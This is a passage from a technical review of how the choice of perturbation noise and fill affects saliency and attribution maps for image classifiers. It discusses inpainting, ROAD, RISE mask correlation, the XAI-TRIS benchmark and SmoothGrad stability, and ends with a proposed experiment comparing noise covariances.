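The deletion scores are better evidence. The inpainted maps scored better on both ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scene photographs, even though the deletion test uses a constant fill, like the original sliding patch and LIME, and one might expect it to favour maps made with that fill.

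Agarwal and Nguyen also examined why the fill matters. A 53-by-53-pixel grey patch entirely outside the object's box still changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for the inpainted patch. About a fifth of LIME's greyed-out pictures were labelled jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). The network was apparently responding to the pattern of grey superpixels, whatever they covered. This is direct evidence for the worry about unnatural inputs, at least for perturbations as drastic as LIME's. The evidence is less relevant to weak noise, which leaves the photograph recognisable.

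A less natural-looking fill can remove more evidence, however. Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds, replaced the bird in four ways and classified the results with a second network, Inception-v3. The network was still right for 26.4% of the blurred birds, 13.3% of the grey ones, 8.9% of the inpainted ones and 4.4% of those filled with independent random noise, which looked the least natural. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps broad shape and colour, which were often enough for the correct label.

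The inpainter also introduces errors into the map. When Agarwal and Nguyen used it to fill in everything except the bird, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. An earlier method that relied on such fills had an object localisation error of 27.9%, compared with 24.03% for MP2 with inpainting, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

### The fill in the test itself

The same problem arises when someone tests a finished map by deleting pixels. With a constant fill, the outline of the deleted region can reveal the object's shape, and a network may recognise the object from that. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a test called ROAD, which replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The values of neighbouring deleted pixels depend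 on one another, so ROAD solves for all of them at once.

This fill follows from the same smoothness assumption as smooth noise with precision matrix L, except that ROAD's average also includes the diagonal neighbours, with smaller weights, and its added noise is independent. Rong and colleagues held the attribution maps fixed and changed only how the test deletes pixels. Two versions of the test, one deleting the most important pixels first and the other the least important, then agreed better on the ranking of attribution methods. ROAD therefore makes the comparison of maps more consistent, but it provides no evidence about the noise used to produce them. Applying ROAD to LEG's benchmark could help show which of the conflicting columns to trust.

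### Random masks with and without correlation

RISE multiplies the picture by masks that hide random cells of a 7 by 7 grid, with softened borders so that the picture fades gradually into a constant colour. It then gives each region the average score of the pictures in which that region stayed visible. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) varied the segments, which segments were hidden, the kind of smoothing and the attribution formula in over 300 combinations, always with the same fill colour. The tests covered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks and took nearly a billion evaluations.

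To compute their score, the symmetric relevance gain, they hide the picture's pixels in ten steps, once starting with the least important and once with the most important. The score is the average class probability in the first case minus the average in the second, in percent, so higher is better.

One of their comparisons comes close to varying only the correlation of the perturbation. Random sampling hides each segment with probability one half, independently of the others. Entropic sampling, which imitates KernelSHAP's default, starts with pictures in which almost nothing or almost everything is hidden. The description implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 between any two segments, since most pictures hide both or neither. The table gives the average scores for four attribution formulas. LIME and SHAP here mean only the regression formulas, and PDA is the original score minus the average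 score with the segment hidden.

| Formula | Independent, 400 runs | Correlated, 400 runs | Independent, 4,000 or 8,000 runs | Correlated, 4,000 or 8,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 22.9 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 14.7 |
| LIME | 24.1 | 15.6 | 25.8 | 18.2 |
| SHAP | 22.3 | 17.3 | 24.0 | 18.8 |
| RISE | 22.9 | 15.0 | 25.6 | 17.8 |

Independent masks give better results in every row, and 400 of them give better results than thousands of correlated ones. Pihlgren and Främling call this surprising, particularly for SHAP. Lower random error in the estimated map can't explain why LIME does better with independent masks. LIME uses an ordinary least-squares fit with 49 segments and an intercept. If the classifier were linear in the segments, the fit would recover their effects exactly from 400 runs, with or without correlation. The difference must therefore come from the classifier's nonlinearity. The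 correlated masks mostly produce near-complete and near-empty pictures, in which adding or removing one segment has little effect on the classifier's output.

The test hides the picture in equal steps, from none of it to all of it. This gives the independent masks an advantage, because the half-hidden pictures they produce are more like the test's middle steps. The correlation also doesn't depend on the distance between segments, so the result is about hiding many segments together, not about hiding neighbouring segments in particular.

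The smoothing in the paper's title refers to the attribution map, not the perturbations. Averaged over the sampling methods, RISE's formula scores 15.9 when every pixel in a segment gets the same value and 17.6 when each pixel gets a weighted mix of nearby segments' values. Both maps come from the same runs with the same soft masks, so the improvement comes from smoothing the map afterwards. Replacing the masks' bilinear softening with a Gaussian blur of 10 pixels changed almost nothing, and Pihlgren and Främling didn't test masks with hard edges, so it is still open whether smooth perturbations help.

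Following the image's contours helped. When superpixels replaced square cells, with the same Gaussian softening, RISE's score rose from 15.8 to 18.0 for one value per segment and from 17.8 to 18.8 for one value per pixel. This suggests a kind of noise that few people seem to consider, which is correlated between pixels of the same object and independent between pixels separated by an edge.

With only 50 random masks, LIME's formula scored 6.8 and PDA's scored 16.0, although LIME's did better than PDA's with 400. When there are about as many masks as unknowns, a least-squares fit can barely separate the segments, and small nonlinearities in the scores produce large errors in the coefficients. A formula that uses the known covariance, as LEG does, avoids this problem.

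### Pictures with known answers

Most of these tests lack a correct map to compare with. For *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) made images in which they knew which pixels carry information about the label. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains a T-shaped or L-shaped figure made of four squares on one of three backgrounds: white noise, noise blurred with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, or an ImageNet photograph. They trained three types of classifier on four tasks and compared sixteen attribution methods. They defined an ideal map as one that marks only the pixels of the figures.

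In most cases, attribution maps were worse on the blurred background than on white noise. When the figure could appear anywhere in any orientation, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the classifier beat nearly all the methods on the blurred background.

This result is not evidence against smooth probing noise. The correlated noise was part of the images, in both training and testing, and Clark and colleagues left each method's own perturbations at their defaults. The figures were also fainter on some backgrounds than on others. In the task where the figure multiplies the background, for example, the parameter for the figure's strength was 0.64 on white noise and 0.04 on blurred noise, because Clark and colleagues chose each value to make the task solvable with at least 80% accuracy. They also trained new classifiers for each background.

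Clark and colleagues attribute the worse maps to suppressor variables, which are pixels that carry no information about the label themselves but help the classifier subtract background brightness from the pixels that do. One measure they use is the share of a map's total absolute value that lies on the figure. The best weights for finding the target (0, 1, 1, 0) in smooth noise are (−0.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.5). A perfectly accurate map of these weights would score only 3/4 = 0.75, because the classifier also uses the two end pixels, which are outside the figure.

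The uncorrected covariance map does better. If the probing noise has the same covariance as the background, that map is again (0, 1, 1, 0) and scores a perfect 1. Leaving out the correction by Σ⁻¹ would therefore improve the score on this benchmark. Clark and colleagues report a related finding from earlier work on linear problems, where the best maps came from activation patterns, which relate each pixel separately to the classifier's output. Anyone who uses XAI-TRIS to compare noise covariances should first decide whether the map should show which pixels carry the label or which pixels the classifier responds to.

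### Stability and closeness to the original gradient

Researchers have at least measured how the strength of independent noise affects saliency maps. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) tested how much a map depends on randomness in training. They split ImageNet's training set into two halves of 500,000 images, trained a ResNet-50 on each, and compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. With plain gradients, the 500 highest-ranked pixels overlapped by 6.1% on average. Averaging over 100 noisy copies, with a noise standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range, raised the overlap to 12.2%. It also raised structural similarity, which reaches 1 for identical images, from 0.163 to 0.227.

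Smoothing therefore doubled the overlap, but most of the top pixels still differed between the two networks. The similarity between different architectures usually rose too, for instance from 0.095 to 0.140 for a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer. It stayed at 0.201 for a Swin transformer and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network.

The drawback of smoothing is that the map moves away from the plain gradient, which Ye and Farnia call lower fidelity. They prove that this distance is at most a constant times σ√p, while their upper bound on the instability falls as a power of 1/σ. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as σ grew, the distance between the two networks' maps shrank steadily and the distance from the plain gradient grew. A map with lower fidelity may still describe the classifier's behaviour better if the plain gradient consists mostly of fluctuations that cancel over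 tiny distances.

The measure of instability also has a weakness. It is the length of the difference between two maps, so it also falls when both maps become fainter. Results in Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, suggest that this matters. On six ImageNet networks, they compared methods including SmoothGrad, with 50 noisy copies and 10% noise, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a black picture to the photograph. When they perturbed the photographs slightly, the largest change in SmoothGrad's map was 5 to 17 times smaller than in the Integrated Gradients map. But when they measured the change relative to the size of the map and of the picture, SmoothGrad was less stable on two of the six networks and about equally stable on two more.

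SmoothGrad also had the lowest insertion score on all six networks. On a ResNet-101, for example, it scored 0.18 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.40. Myana and colleagues didn't test the plain gradient, so it isn't clear how much of the low score comes from the noise and how much from not integrating gradients along a path. Neither they nor Ye and Farnia varied the noise covariance.

Ye and Farnia's two limits can be extended to correlated noise. The limit on the distance from the plain gradient depends on the typical length of the noise vector, which is at most √tr(Σ), so two kinds of noise with the same average pixel variance have the same limit. In the limit on instability, the smallest standard deviation of the noise in any direction replaces σ. On a 224 by 224 picture, with average pixel variance held equal, this is about a third of σ for smooth noise with covariance M⁻¹ and less than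 a hundredth of σ for checkerboard noise with covariance M. Smooth noise protects least against differences between networks in the finest patterns, and checkerboard noise protects least against differences in the broadest ones. These are worst cases, so either noise could still produce stable maps in practice.

### An experiment that isolates the covariance

An experiment could settle much of this with existing tools. It would use the same trained network, photographs and grid of patches to compare three covariances: σ²I, M⁻¹ and M, with the last two rescaled to the same average variance as the first. All three comparisons would use the LEG formula with the same number of runs and subtract f(x₀) from the score. They would also transform the same independent Gaussian numbers into the three kinds of noise, so that chance variation in the draws affects all three similarly. The photographs'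 pixel values need to be far enough from both ends of the brightness range to avoid clipping when noise is added.

Stein's identity provides a correct answer to compare maps against, which masking tests lack. For each covariance, the LEG map from infinitely many runs equals the smoothed gradient under the same noise. An experimenter with access to the network can compute this target directly by averaging gradients over many thousands of noisy copies of the image and summing them within each patch. The gradients must keep their signs, as Sarpong and Commey point out. The squared distance between a LEG map and the target for its covariance then measures the random error, and the distance between the targets for two covariances measures how much the choice of covariance changes the quantity being estimated.

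The experiment should test each covariance with and without the total variation penalty, because Luo and colleagues predict that independent noise works better without it and checkerboard noise works better with it. Setting the limit L_tv to a fixed fraction of L_max can remove different amounts of detail under different covariances, so it is fairer to choose, for each covariance, the fraction that gives the lowest error on a separate set of photographs.

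A simple linear classifier is a useful first test because the outcome is already known from theory. Suppose the classifier sums the values in the central 10 by 10 block of a 28 by 28 grid. To reach the same error over the whole map, plain LEG should need about 45% as many runs with checkerboard noise as with independent noise, and about 37 times as many with smooth noise. A program that doesn't reproduce these ratios has a mistake. If the classifier's weights are unrelated, independent noise should need the fewest runs.

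A second round on the real network should adjust σ in each arm until the variance of the score, instead of the variance of the pixels, is equal across arms. This would separate the effect of correlation from that of a larger neighbourhood by showing how much of the difference between the targets remains.

Masking tests could then compare the three target maps without sampling error, using several fills, including ROAD's. If one covariance produced the better map only under one fill, that advantage would reflect the choice of test more than the noise.

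Three covariances with 6,000 evaluations on each of 500 photographs require 9 million evaluations, which the versions with and without the penalty can share. Ten repetitions would take 90 million, about a tenth of what Pihlgren and Främling used.
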